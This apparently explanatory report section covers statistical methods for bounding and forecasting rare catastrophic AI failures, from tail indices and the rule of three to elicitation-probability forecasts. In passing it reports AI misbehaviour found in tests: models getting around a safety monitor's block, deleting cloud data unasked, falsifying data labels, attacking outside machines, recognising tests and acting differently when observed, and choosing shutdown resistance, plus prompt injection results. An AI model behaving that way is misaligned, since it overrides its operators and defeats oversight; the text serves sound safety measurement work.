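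**Irreversible harm.** A harm that grows and is hard to stop, like a fire, has a very fat tail, limited only by how much there is to destroy. Deepfake software is a documented example of something nobody can withdraw from circulation. Users had copied the tools thousands of times on the code-sharing site GitHub before any authority took an interest. Abraham and colleagues found that the risk, adjusted for press attention and the availability of the tools, rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the next 43 months, but never crossed their threshold for an outbreak. In this case, irreversibility led to a lasting rise in the average risk, with no sign of a single enormous event.

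A sudden jump in what AI systems can do may make losses appear without warning, but it doesn't make them fat-tailed without an additional assumption. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models a system that is safe until some quantity, such as computing power, passes a critical value. In the paper's main example, the system's state then moves by the square root of the distance past that value. If the loss is the square of the state, it is proportional to the distance, so its tail is exactly as fat as the tail of the quantity that crossed the threshold.

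These mechanisms make a fat tail plausible for some AI harms and much less plausible for others, but they aren't enough to estimate a tail index. The case is strongest for cyberattacks, where attackers choose their targets and shared software has already led to very unequal losses. It is weaker for harms such as bad medical advice, which usually hurts one patient at a time, unless a single flaw causes everyone to get the same bad advice.

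### Slow adoption and existing safeguards

The best-known case against expecting sudden catastrophe is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" but still consider it important. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan compared AI to electricity and said bottlenecks would spread its effects, good and bad, over decades.

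On accidents, they argue that organisations give a system power in stages. An AI that takes instructions too literally will break traffic laws while fetching paperclips, and its owners will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. Financial controls, safety regulation and human sign-off add further barriers between a faulty model and a disaster.

Gradual adoption can make the tail much thinner if the checks along the way are good and dangerous flaws show up while the system can still do little harm. Suppose a system has to pass a new check each time the harm it could do grows tenfold. If each check catches 90% of the dangerous flaws that reach it, flaws that can do ten times the harm are a tenth as common, which gives a tail index of 1. If each check catches 99%, the index is 2, and the largest disasters add little to the total harm. If each check catches only half,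 the index is about 0.3, and the largest disasters account for nearly all the harm.

Critics dispute both conditions. The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to advance far faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do, replies that the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads. It cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. Much of this use happens without the institutional approval that the staged argument depends on.

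The other condition fails if a model behaves well in tests and badly once it has power. All the checks would then share a blind spot, and a flaw that passed one would probably pass the rest. In the example above, the 90% catch rate would apply once instead of at every stage, so one dangerous flaw in ten would reach the highest-stakes stage. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. They argue that better AI also improves detection, and that developers can examine a model's internals and add defences outside it.

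They also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its operators never intended, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that we don't know whether the true risk is zero and that research could find out. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the matter. The AI Futures Project objects to giving a risk lower priority on these grounds. The label describes the evidence fairly, but not knowing whether a tail exists is no reason to assume that it doesn't.

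Slow adoption offers much less protection against deliberate misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute). An attacker doesn't have to wait for a hospital to approve a new tool. On misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan's case depends on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do. They point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years and have become a standard part of defence. A biological attack still requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make each harder to acquire.

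But they also recall that early internet worms completely upset the balance for a while, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who worries that new models have dangerous abilities that even their developers did not foresee. On either account, the tail could be fatter in the months after a new capability spreads than after defenders catch up.

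### Many smaller harms

Some researchers think it is a mistake to emphasize single disasters. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" existential risk, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, from "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken political and economic institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend shifting attention to inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, though they doubt these would end in an existential catastrophe.

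Accumulating harms can produce a thin or a fat tail, depending on how they combine. If they add up, as shark attacks do, the tail stays thin. If each harm makes the next more likely or more damaging, they can multiply and produce a fat tail. A society with weakened institutions could then suffer an enormous loss from a shock it would once have absorbed. Kasirzadeh's account allows for such a loss, so it differs from the decisive view mainly on what to watch beforehand. A tail index fitted to separate incidents would not capture this build-up.

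A related objection is that talk of catastrophe draws attention and money away from people whom AI is already harming. Li and colleagues describe a widening divide between the two concerns. They support some work on existential risk but argue for addressing harms that have already occurred, which are likely to continue and may accumulate into worse ones. This argument is about priorities and could be right even if the tail is very fat. Their study maps incidents and does not test whether attention to one concern reduces attention to the other. Some measures, such as incident reporting and better defences for hospitals, address both.

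Narayanan and Kapoor point out that restricting powerful models to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence but would also concentrate power, one of the gradual harms that worry them most. Openly releasing models has the opposite effects. A planner choosing between these policies has to judge which danger is larger.

### Observations that would separate the views

The most useful evidence would come from mandatory reports of losses, in dollars or casualties, and of how much the AI was used, just as California requires reports of collisions and miles driven. Analysts could then draw a maximum-to-sum plot for AI. If AI is a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, the ratio of the largest loss to the total should fall towards zero. If the ratio stays high, or if each new record loss is several times the last, a fat tail becomes much more likely. A single huge loss would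 shift opinion much faster than years without one.

Investigations of large failures could test the staged-adoption argument. If the same flaw had usually caused smaller trouble earlier, the checks had a chance to work, and better checks would thin the tail. Repeated large failures without smaller ones first would count against the argument. It would also help to record how many users and firms each flaw reached and how long the developer took to withdraw it, which would show how fast harm spreads and how fast people stop it. For misuse, it would help to compare the damage done after a new capability spreads with the time defenders take to adapt, especially in poorly protected places such as schools.

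Other predictions are less informative about the tail. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about AI's skill at forecasting and persuasion have failed or soon will. That would count against their view of what AI can do, but very capable systems could still cause many small losses.

Evidence for the accumulative view would be a steady rise in fraud losses, distrust of the news and the concentration of power, while the largest single incidents stayed modest. Someone who watched only for disasters would miss these trends.

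## Bounding the rate of a failure that has never been seen

A record without catastrophes is weak evidence of safety, but it suggests that the failure isn't common, because a common failure would probably have turned up by now. Statisticians can use the record to calculate an upper limit on how often the failure happens, though this limit doesn't measure how much harm one failure would do.

### The rule of three

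Suppose a failure has the same chance p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. For 99% confidence, it becomes 4.6.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a test by Schoen and colleagues in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed none of the misbehaviour under study in 2,800 rollouts (complete runs of the model on a task). The rule gives an upper limit of 0.11% on the failure rate. If people used such a model a million times a day, that limit would allow anywhere from zero to about 1,070 failures daily.

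The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one in 20 tests of this size would show no failures. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the limit, because that chance also depends on what one believed about the rate before the test.

### Zero counts for GPT-6 Astra

Developers often publish a system card, a report on safety tests, when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports zero failures on several tests. One test examined what Astra did after a second model, Auto-review, blocked one of its commands as unsafe. Astra never tried to get around the block, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 5% of rollouts. The upper bound on Astra's true rate depends on the number of rollouts. Zero attempts in 300 rollouts would be consistent with a true rate as high as 1%, and zero in 30,000 with a rate as high as 0.01%.

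The card also reports that OpenAI reran 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra, and an automated monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. No task received a 4, the rating for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, so the upper limit on the rate of such behaviour is 0.0055%, or about 55 cases in a million tasks. The monitor gave 34 tasks a 3, for things like deleting cloud data without asking. Those 34 cases are enough to estimate the rate itself, rather than only an upper limit, at 0.063% give or take about a third.

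The other zero comes from Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. It gave Astra a simulated research task and found no falsified data labels in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. That puts an upper limit of 0.015% on the rate, but only for users who include such an explanation. Without it, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%.

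These limits also hold only if the tester notices every failure. If a monitor catches only a fraction d of failures, the limit becomes 3/(n × d), so missing half the failures doubles the limit. OpenAI's monitor relies on the model's written reasoning to identify misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than its predecessor's did.

A failure may have gone unseen because nobody has looked for it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs only after OpenAI had disclosed an incident. The review found cases where Claude models had attacked real machines during hacking exercises. The earliest had happened about five months before, and until the review Anthropic's record would have looked clean.

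### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked this out for software that runs continuously. They used a gamma distribution as the prior, with parameters a and b that act roughly like a failures already seen in b hours. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

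((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a.

If an observer starts out treating every rate as equally plausible, a is 1 and b is 0, so the chance is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, this is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give only even odds of getting through another thousand. The 95% limit on the rate is again 3/t₀, and this observer really can claim a 95% chance that the rate is below it.

Other priors give different answers. Setting a to one half, a common choice that puts more weight on low rates, raises the probability of another failure-free run of the same length to 71% and lowers the upper limit on the failure rate to 1.9/t₀.

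The prior matters even more when someone has definite views about the system. Suppose a model is either safe, failing once in a million uses, or flawed, failing once in a thousand. An analyst who initially gives the flawed version a 10% chance will lower that to 0.7% after 2,800 clean rollouts, and should expect about 8 failures in a million uses. An analyst who starts at 50% will end at about 6% after the same rollouts and should expect about 58 failures, roughly seven times as many.

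Littlewood and Strigini also asked what prior would justify 50% confidence in a million failure-free hours after a thousand-hour test without failure. In their most favourable example, the observer had to start out 46% confident that the system would last a million hours. The test raised that to 50%, so nearly all the confidence came from the prior.

### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for critical systems. This target is reasonable, because a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But with no prior knowledge, testers would need to see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to give the system even odds of running another billion without one. They would need three billion under the rule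 of three to put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at the target.

AI developers would face a similar problem. Suppose a model is used a million times a day. To show with 95% confidence that it fails catastrophically no more than once a decade on average, they would need about 11 billion trials without such a failure, which is three times the number of uses in the decade.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), looking back after 20 years, acknowledges that cheap simulation has made much longer tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results can recognise a failure. The paper also rejects the idea that testing has one fixed limit for all software. How strong a claim the evidence supports depends on the system and on how confident one needs to be.

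A developer's track record provides limited evidence that its next product will meet the target. If all n of its previous products met the target and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four successes out of four, that chance is 83%. This assumes the new product is similar to the old ones, which is doubtful when each AI model has new abilities.

Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on nearly perfect software. British nuclear guidance at the time did not allow the assumption that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had done in tests. Plants needed separate safety mechanisms to reduce the risk further.

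### Driverless cars and 275 million miles

Driverless cars have one of the largest real records to which these formulas apply. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. This follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. They considered such a test impractical because 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to complete it.

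The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from about 220 million three months earlier. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in July.

The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or roughly 183 instead of 1,024. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures are about 3 and 58. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the American road safety institute IIHS, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles.

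Passing 275 million miles proves much less about deaths, because Kalra and Paddock's figure requires a record with no deaths and there has been at least one. According to the incident tracker Humanoid Liability, a speeding Tesla hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco in January 2025, including an empty Waymo, and a man died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death on record, the upper limit rises from 3/n to 4.7/n, and the required distance to about 435 million miles.

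The comparison is also uneven because the national rate includes freeways and motorcycles, while Waymo's figures cover only surface streets in five urban areas. Waymo says it has not driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths.

Showing that driverless cars are safer than people can take much longer. Kalra and Paddock estimated that the cars would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a 20% lower death rate. If robotaxis had 80% fewer deaths, about 580 million miles would probably be enough, because human drivers would have about six deaths over that distance and the robotaxis about one. Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027 at its spring 2026 pace. Until then, the case that its cars prevent deaths relies on extrapolating from less serious crashes.

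### Trials that are not independent

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. Suppose the 2,800 rollouts were 100 runs on each of 28 prompts, and each prompt either always caused the failure or never did. Repeating a prompt would add no evidence, so there would be only 28 effective trials, and the limit would be about 10% instead of 0.11%. A real model may fail on only some runs of a prompt, so the effective number of trials usually lies between the number of prompts and the number of rollouts.

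Common-cause failures are harder to bound because they provide fewer independent trials. If a bad software update could disable every robotaxi in a fleet at once, each update counts as one trial, however many miles the cars drive afterwards. After fifty safe updates, the upper limit on the chance of such a failure is still about 6% per update. A large record of individual uses can therefore give a tight limit on small, separate failures but only a very loose one on failures that would harm everyone at once.

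### Test inputs unlike real use

An upper bound on the failure rate from testing applies to real use only if the test inputs are a fair sample of the real ones. If testers leave out a kind of request that makes up 1% of real use, and the model fails on 10% of those requests, it will fail about 1,000 times in a million uses, no matter how many tests it passes on other requests.

A small change in instructions can greatly change how often a failure occurs. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they explicitly ruled it out. A test of 100 runs with the explicit wording would have had about a two-in-three chance of finding no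 attacks. That result would have suggested an upper limit of 3% on the attack rate, a quarter of the rate observed when the instructions didn't mention the restriction.

Some tests only ask a model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are a poor guide to how the model behaves as an agent with tools. A questionnaire might state in one paragraph that the model is about to be replaced and could copy itself, then ask whether it would. A real agent would have to piece this together from emails, chats and files, and could act on it over many steps. They acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary, but the burden of proof should be on whoever uses the answers to set an upper limit on agents' failure rate.

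A limit on the failure rate based on ordinary users also doesn't cover deliberate attacks. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Astra against attacks hidden in material that an agent might read, such as web pages. OpenAI reports that, with 15 attempts per scenario, at least one attack succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios.

### Systems that change after testing

Strictly, only trials since the last change count toward the bound. Littlewood and Strigini point out that fixing one fault can introduce another, which could be arbitrarily bad. In some large programs, fixes eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

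Waymo combines miles from all its software releases. This is a reasonable way to measure its service's effect on road safety so far, but it provides weaker evidence about the newest release. If a release had driven only the miles from spring 2026, roughly 51 million, without a death, the upper limit on its death rate would be 5.8 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Waymo evaluates each release separately before deploying it, so its argument for a new release also depends on those evaluations.

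An AI system can change while its model stays the same. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, and by September 29 the company had built always-on agents called dots on it. An agent that runs all the time has more opportunities to fail than a chatbot that answers one question, so an upper bound on the failure rate per conversation doesn't carry over to the agent.

### Models that recognise a test

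A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass a million trials and still fail often in real use. Running more of the same tests would lower the calculated upper limit on its failure rate without making that limit more trustworthy.

Current models often recognise tests. When OpenAI reran its employees' coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of cases. The rate was 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. In Apollo's tests, the figure was 41.1% at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and only three days of testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

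To check whether awareness of being tested explained its results, OpenAI removed the tasks where either model mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than its predecessor. This makes it less likely that Astra improved only because it knew it was being observed, but the check cannot detect awareness that a model leaves out of its reasoning. OpenAI also had another model compare simulated runs with the originals and pick out the real one. It picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

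Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the hacking exercises, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it may have attacked outside targets only because it believed they were fake. The UK AI Security Institute is running further experiments to test this. It notes that models from other developers have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so a model's belief that its target is fake offers little protection.

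## Forecasting the worst case from near-failures

The rule of three uses only whether each trial failed. A model that never came close to failing in 1,000 trials gets the same upper limit on its failure rate, 0.3%, as a model that came close in dozens. Evaluators who can also measure how close each trial came to failure can sometimes forecast the worst inputs in a much larger deployment. Hydrologists similarly estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of yearly high-water marks.

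### The theorem on maxima

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem does for the largest value in a sample roughly what the central limit theorem does for the average. Take n independent draws from one distribution, keep the largest, and let n grow. If the distribution of that maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a fixed shape, the shape must be one of three types:

- **Fréchet**, for fat tails. Ten times as many draws multiply the typical maximum by a constant, which is about 7 for a tail index of 1.16.
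- **Gumbel**, for most thin tails with no upper limit, and also for the log-normal. For an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, ten times as many draws add 2.3 to the typical maximum.
- **Weibull**, for many quantities with a hard upper limit. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, ten times as many draws shrink the gap between the maximum and 1 to about a tenth.

The three possible limiting distributions for the maximum correspond to positive, zero and negative values of the shape parameter in the generalized Pareto distribution, which Cirillo and Taleb fitted to epidemics. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the maximum settles into any of these distributions. When it does, a forecaster can use only the highest few draws to estimate how the maximum will grow.

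### From near-failures to a forecast

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to chatbots. It measures closeness to failure by the elicitation probability p, the chance that a given query makes the model produce a specified behaviour. If p is one in 10,000, a tester who asks once will almost certainly get a harmless answer, but someone who asks 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

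The forecast takes four steps:

1. Draw m queries at random and measure p for each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores. About i/(m + 1) of all queries should score above the i-th highest, which gives an estimate of the survival function S at that score. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, through the ten points.
4. To forecast the worst of n queries, set S to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert the result back into a probability.

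The double logarithm is needed because p can't exceed 1. A rising straight line through the probabilities, or through their logarithms, would eventually pass 100%, but the score has no upper limit. It is −2.6 when p is one in a million, 0.4 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 99%. Cirillo and Taleb stretched the scale of death tolls because death tolls also have an upper limit.

The line should be straight if the scores are of the Gumbel type, whose tail falls exponentially. Jones and colleagues support this assumption by analogy with training, where a model's error tends to fall as a power of the amount of computation used. Trying many queries and keeping the most effective one is also a kind of search, so −ln p for that query might fall as a power of the number tried. The analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but it doesn't prove that one will fit.

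Jones and colleagues call this relationship a power law. It describes how the chance of failure varies from query to query, not how much damage a failure would do, so it doesn't imply that the harm has a fat tail.

### A worked example

Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have a p of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% have a p of at least one in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, as the queries become ten times rarer. If the line stays straight, −ln p falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

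| Queries | −ln p | Score ψ | p of the worst query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

An evaluator who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures, yet the forecast for 100,000 queries includes one that fails about 1.7% of the time. The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the failure rate at the top 0.1% had been only one in 30,000, the forecast failure rate for the worst of 100,000 queries would have been 0.3%.

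### Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three measures of deployment risk. One is worst-query risk, the highest p among the n queries, which the table shows. It matters most when a single person with the right prompt could do great harm.

Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen threshold, so it counts queries that produce the behaviour routinely. In the example, about one query in 2.6 million would have a p above 10%, and one in 2.4 billion above 50%.

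Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The chance of at least one failure can be high even when each query is unlikely to cause one. In the example, it is about 12% for 100,000 queries and 74% for a million, although the worst query in the million is expected to fail only 6.5% of the time. The line implies an average of about 1.3 failures per million queries, less than 1/2,000 of the 0.3% limit from the rule of three. Measuring near-failures can therefore give a much more precise estimate, but only if the line stays straight.

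### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse such requests wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. In most tests, the behaviour they measured was the model producing one fixed sentence containing a key fact, because a single pass through a model gives that sentence's exact probability. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all from 2024. They made forecasts from evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the actual maximum among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

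The forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the study for general readers, reports 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been wrong by many orders of magnitude. Many of the probabilities were so small that even an error this large would make no practical difference.

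The average error was almost five times smaller with evaluations of 1,000 queries than with 100. This may be because the ten highest scores out of 100 are the top tenth, which isn't far into the tail.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so lets ordinary queries determine the shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues' method forecasts the level that one query in n exceeds. The highest of n queries exceeds that level 63% of the time, so even a perfect estimate would be too low that often. The method is therefore more cautious than Jones and colleagues suggest, because they assume an unbiased method would be too low only half the time.

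The straight line's advantage over the log-normal fit was much larger for behaviour frequency than for aggregate risk. For behaviour frequency, the straight line was typically wrong by a factor of 6 and the log-normal fit by a factor of about 4,500. For aggregate risk, the factors were about 20 and 330.

The probability that a model produces one fixed sentence is a poor measure of danger, because the model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, though the deployments had at most 10,000 queries. When p stayed below 50% throughout the evaluation but exceeded it in deployment, the forecast also exceeded 50% three quarters of the time.

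Another test used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model. The researchers forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be, under the worst of these prompts, to choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as resisting a shutdown. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's doubts about questionnaires apply to this test too.

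Measuring p is harder with current models because they often reason at length before answering, so a single pass doesn't give the probability of the final answer. Evaluators have to sample many complete responses or use a shortcut such as importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, for which plain sampling takes too much compute.

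*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a way to estimate p with less compute and makes a similar forecast. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 queries, it reliably forecast the chance that the worst query in the remaining 70% would exceed various thresholds. This was a fairly easy test, because the set consisted of 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, and the simulated deployment was little more than twice the size of the evaluation.

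### Noise, curvature and missing kinds of input

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) mathematically splits the error in these forecasts into parts due to noise, curvature and missing kinds of input.

Noise comes from which queries happen to end up in the evaluation. Apart from its scale, it is the same for every model, and it usually makes forecasts too high. The method treats the top score among 1,000 queries as a one-in-1,001 event, but on a logarithmic scale the top score is on average about as rare as one in 1,800. The fitted line therefore rises too fast. When the tail is perfectly straight and the deployment is 100 times the size of the evaluation, the average forecast is what one would expect for a deployment 4.6 times as large as the actual one. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove this bias but not the random scatter.

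If the tail curves, a straight-line forecast is wrong. It is too low if the scores have a fatter tail than an exponential distribution, because the highest scores in deployment rise above the line, and too high if the tail is thinner.

The most dangerous errors come from kinds of input missing from the evaluation. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that works well against the model. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including no such query, while a deployment of 100,000 will include about ten. The line is then fitted only to the common queries. Anthropic compares the method to predicting the temperature deep in a lake from measurements near the surface. But many lakes have a layer where the temperature suddenly drops, and measurements taken above that layer would not show it.

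Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on 85,601 toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word, using 44 prompts for each forecast. The eleven models came from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families and ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest below the true worst probability, the true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no consistent trend as models got larger.

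Noise should have pushed these forecasts up on average, so the likely cause is the shape of the tails. Either the tails curved upwards, or the 44 prompts left out rare, especially risky kinds of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum don't separate these two causes for the eleven models. The small evaluations probably contributed too, since the ten highest scores out of 44 are almost a quarter of the sample.

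The forecasts can also be too high. In a related test on the smallest Qwen3 model, with deployments ten times as large as the evaluation, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts, close with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. Forecasts can be too high when scores have an upper limit just beyond the range seen in the evaluation. A developer therefore can't correct the forecasts by always adding the same safety margin.

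### Training a model to fail predictably

A forecasting formula can't help if the evaluation contains no sign of the riskiest inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model so that its worst failures follow the forecast line. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small evaluation and a large simulated deployment. They use the evaluation to forecast the highest scores in the deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

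The main test with language models was a game in which a small Qwen3 model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were optimised attacks, so an evaluation of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold on new passwords, and a typical forecast went from being off by a factor of about 57 to less than 2. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecast without changing the model, cut the squared error less than 6-fold.

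A model can also become predictable by failing everywhere. In one run without safeguards, the forecast's squared error fell by a factor of about nine, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks adjustments that would improve the forecast by raising a risk score. With this safeguard, the highest chance of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

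In the other main test, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, which appeared in only about 0.15% of layouts. Training for predictability cut the forecast's squared error 14-fold, about the same as the 15-fold cut from ordinary training to perform the task better. After a simple statistical correction to both forecasts, training for predictability did better, cutting the error 52-fold compared with 26-fold for ordinary training.

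The evidence from real prompts is weaker. The first training runs on toxic WildChat prompts damaged the models so badly that most of their replies were strings of asterisks, and Schwarzer and Niekum discount those results. Gentler training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

A model might also learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer. The password game scored only the first word or word fragment of each reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked about 8,000 longer replies from a larger model. It leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards.

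The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading models have. The training also requires risk scores for a set of inputs as large as the simulated deployment, so it is more useful to a developer who needs many forecasts for similar sets of inputs than to one who needs a single forecast before a release.

### When to distrust a forecast

A developer with 100,000 past queries can check its forecasting method by making a forecast from 1,000 of them and seeing whether the rest follow the line. If the highest scores curve away from the line, or a separate group sits well above it, the developer has little reason to extend it. Even a good fit supports only a limited extrapolation. Jones and colleagues tested deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the evaluation, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line by a factor of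 a million.

The forecast also assumes that evaluation and deployment draw on the same mix of queries. In one version of the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum evaluated the model only on the mildest family of prompts and deployed it on the others. The typical error grew from a factor of about 57 to about 5,000. They also prove that two sets of queries can be nearly identical by common statistical measures and still have very different worst cases, because a few extremely risky queries barely affect those measures. A new product or group of users could therefore invalidate a forecast even if most queries look the same as before, and so could a model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

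Attackers who adapt are a more serious problem. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't, so each query was an independent draw from the same source. A real attacker can keep the prompts that almost work, modify them and share the best ones. Later queries are then riskier than earlier ones, so the line no longer describes them.

An attacker can also send the same prompt repeatedly. In the worked example, the worst of 100,000 queries succeeds 1.7% of the time, but someone who sends it 100 times has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. The forecast of aggregate risk doesn't cover this, because it assumes one answer per query.

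Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. This could reveal a gradual rise in risk while there is still time to respond. It would help much less against a new attack that works on the first try, because no near-failures would precede it.

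## Making rare failures frequent enough to measure

Forecasts of the worst query start from measured elicitation probabilities, and small probabilities take many rollouts to measure. If a model fails with probability p, counting failures in n rollouts gives an estimate whose standard error is about 1/√(np) of the true rate. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true rate therefore takes about 100 failures, which means ten million rollouts for a failure rate of one in 100,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 100 billion rollouts for a rate of one in a billion.

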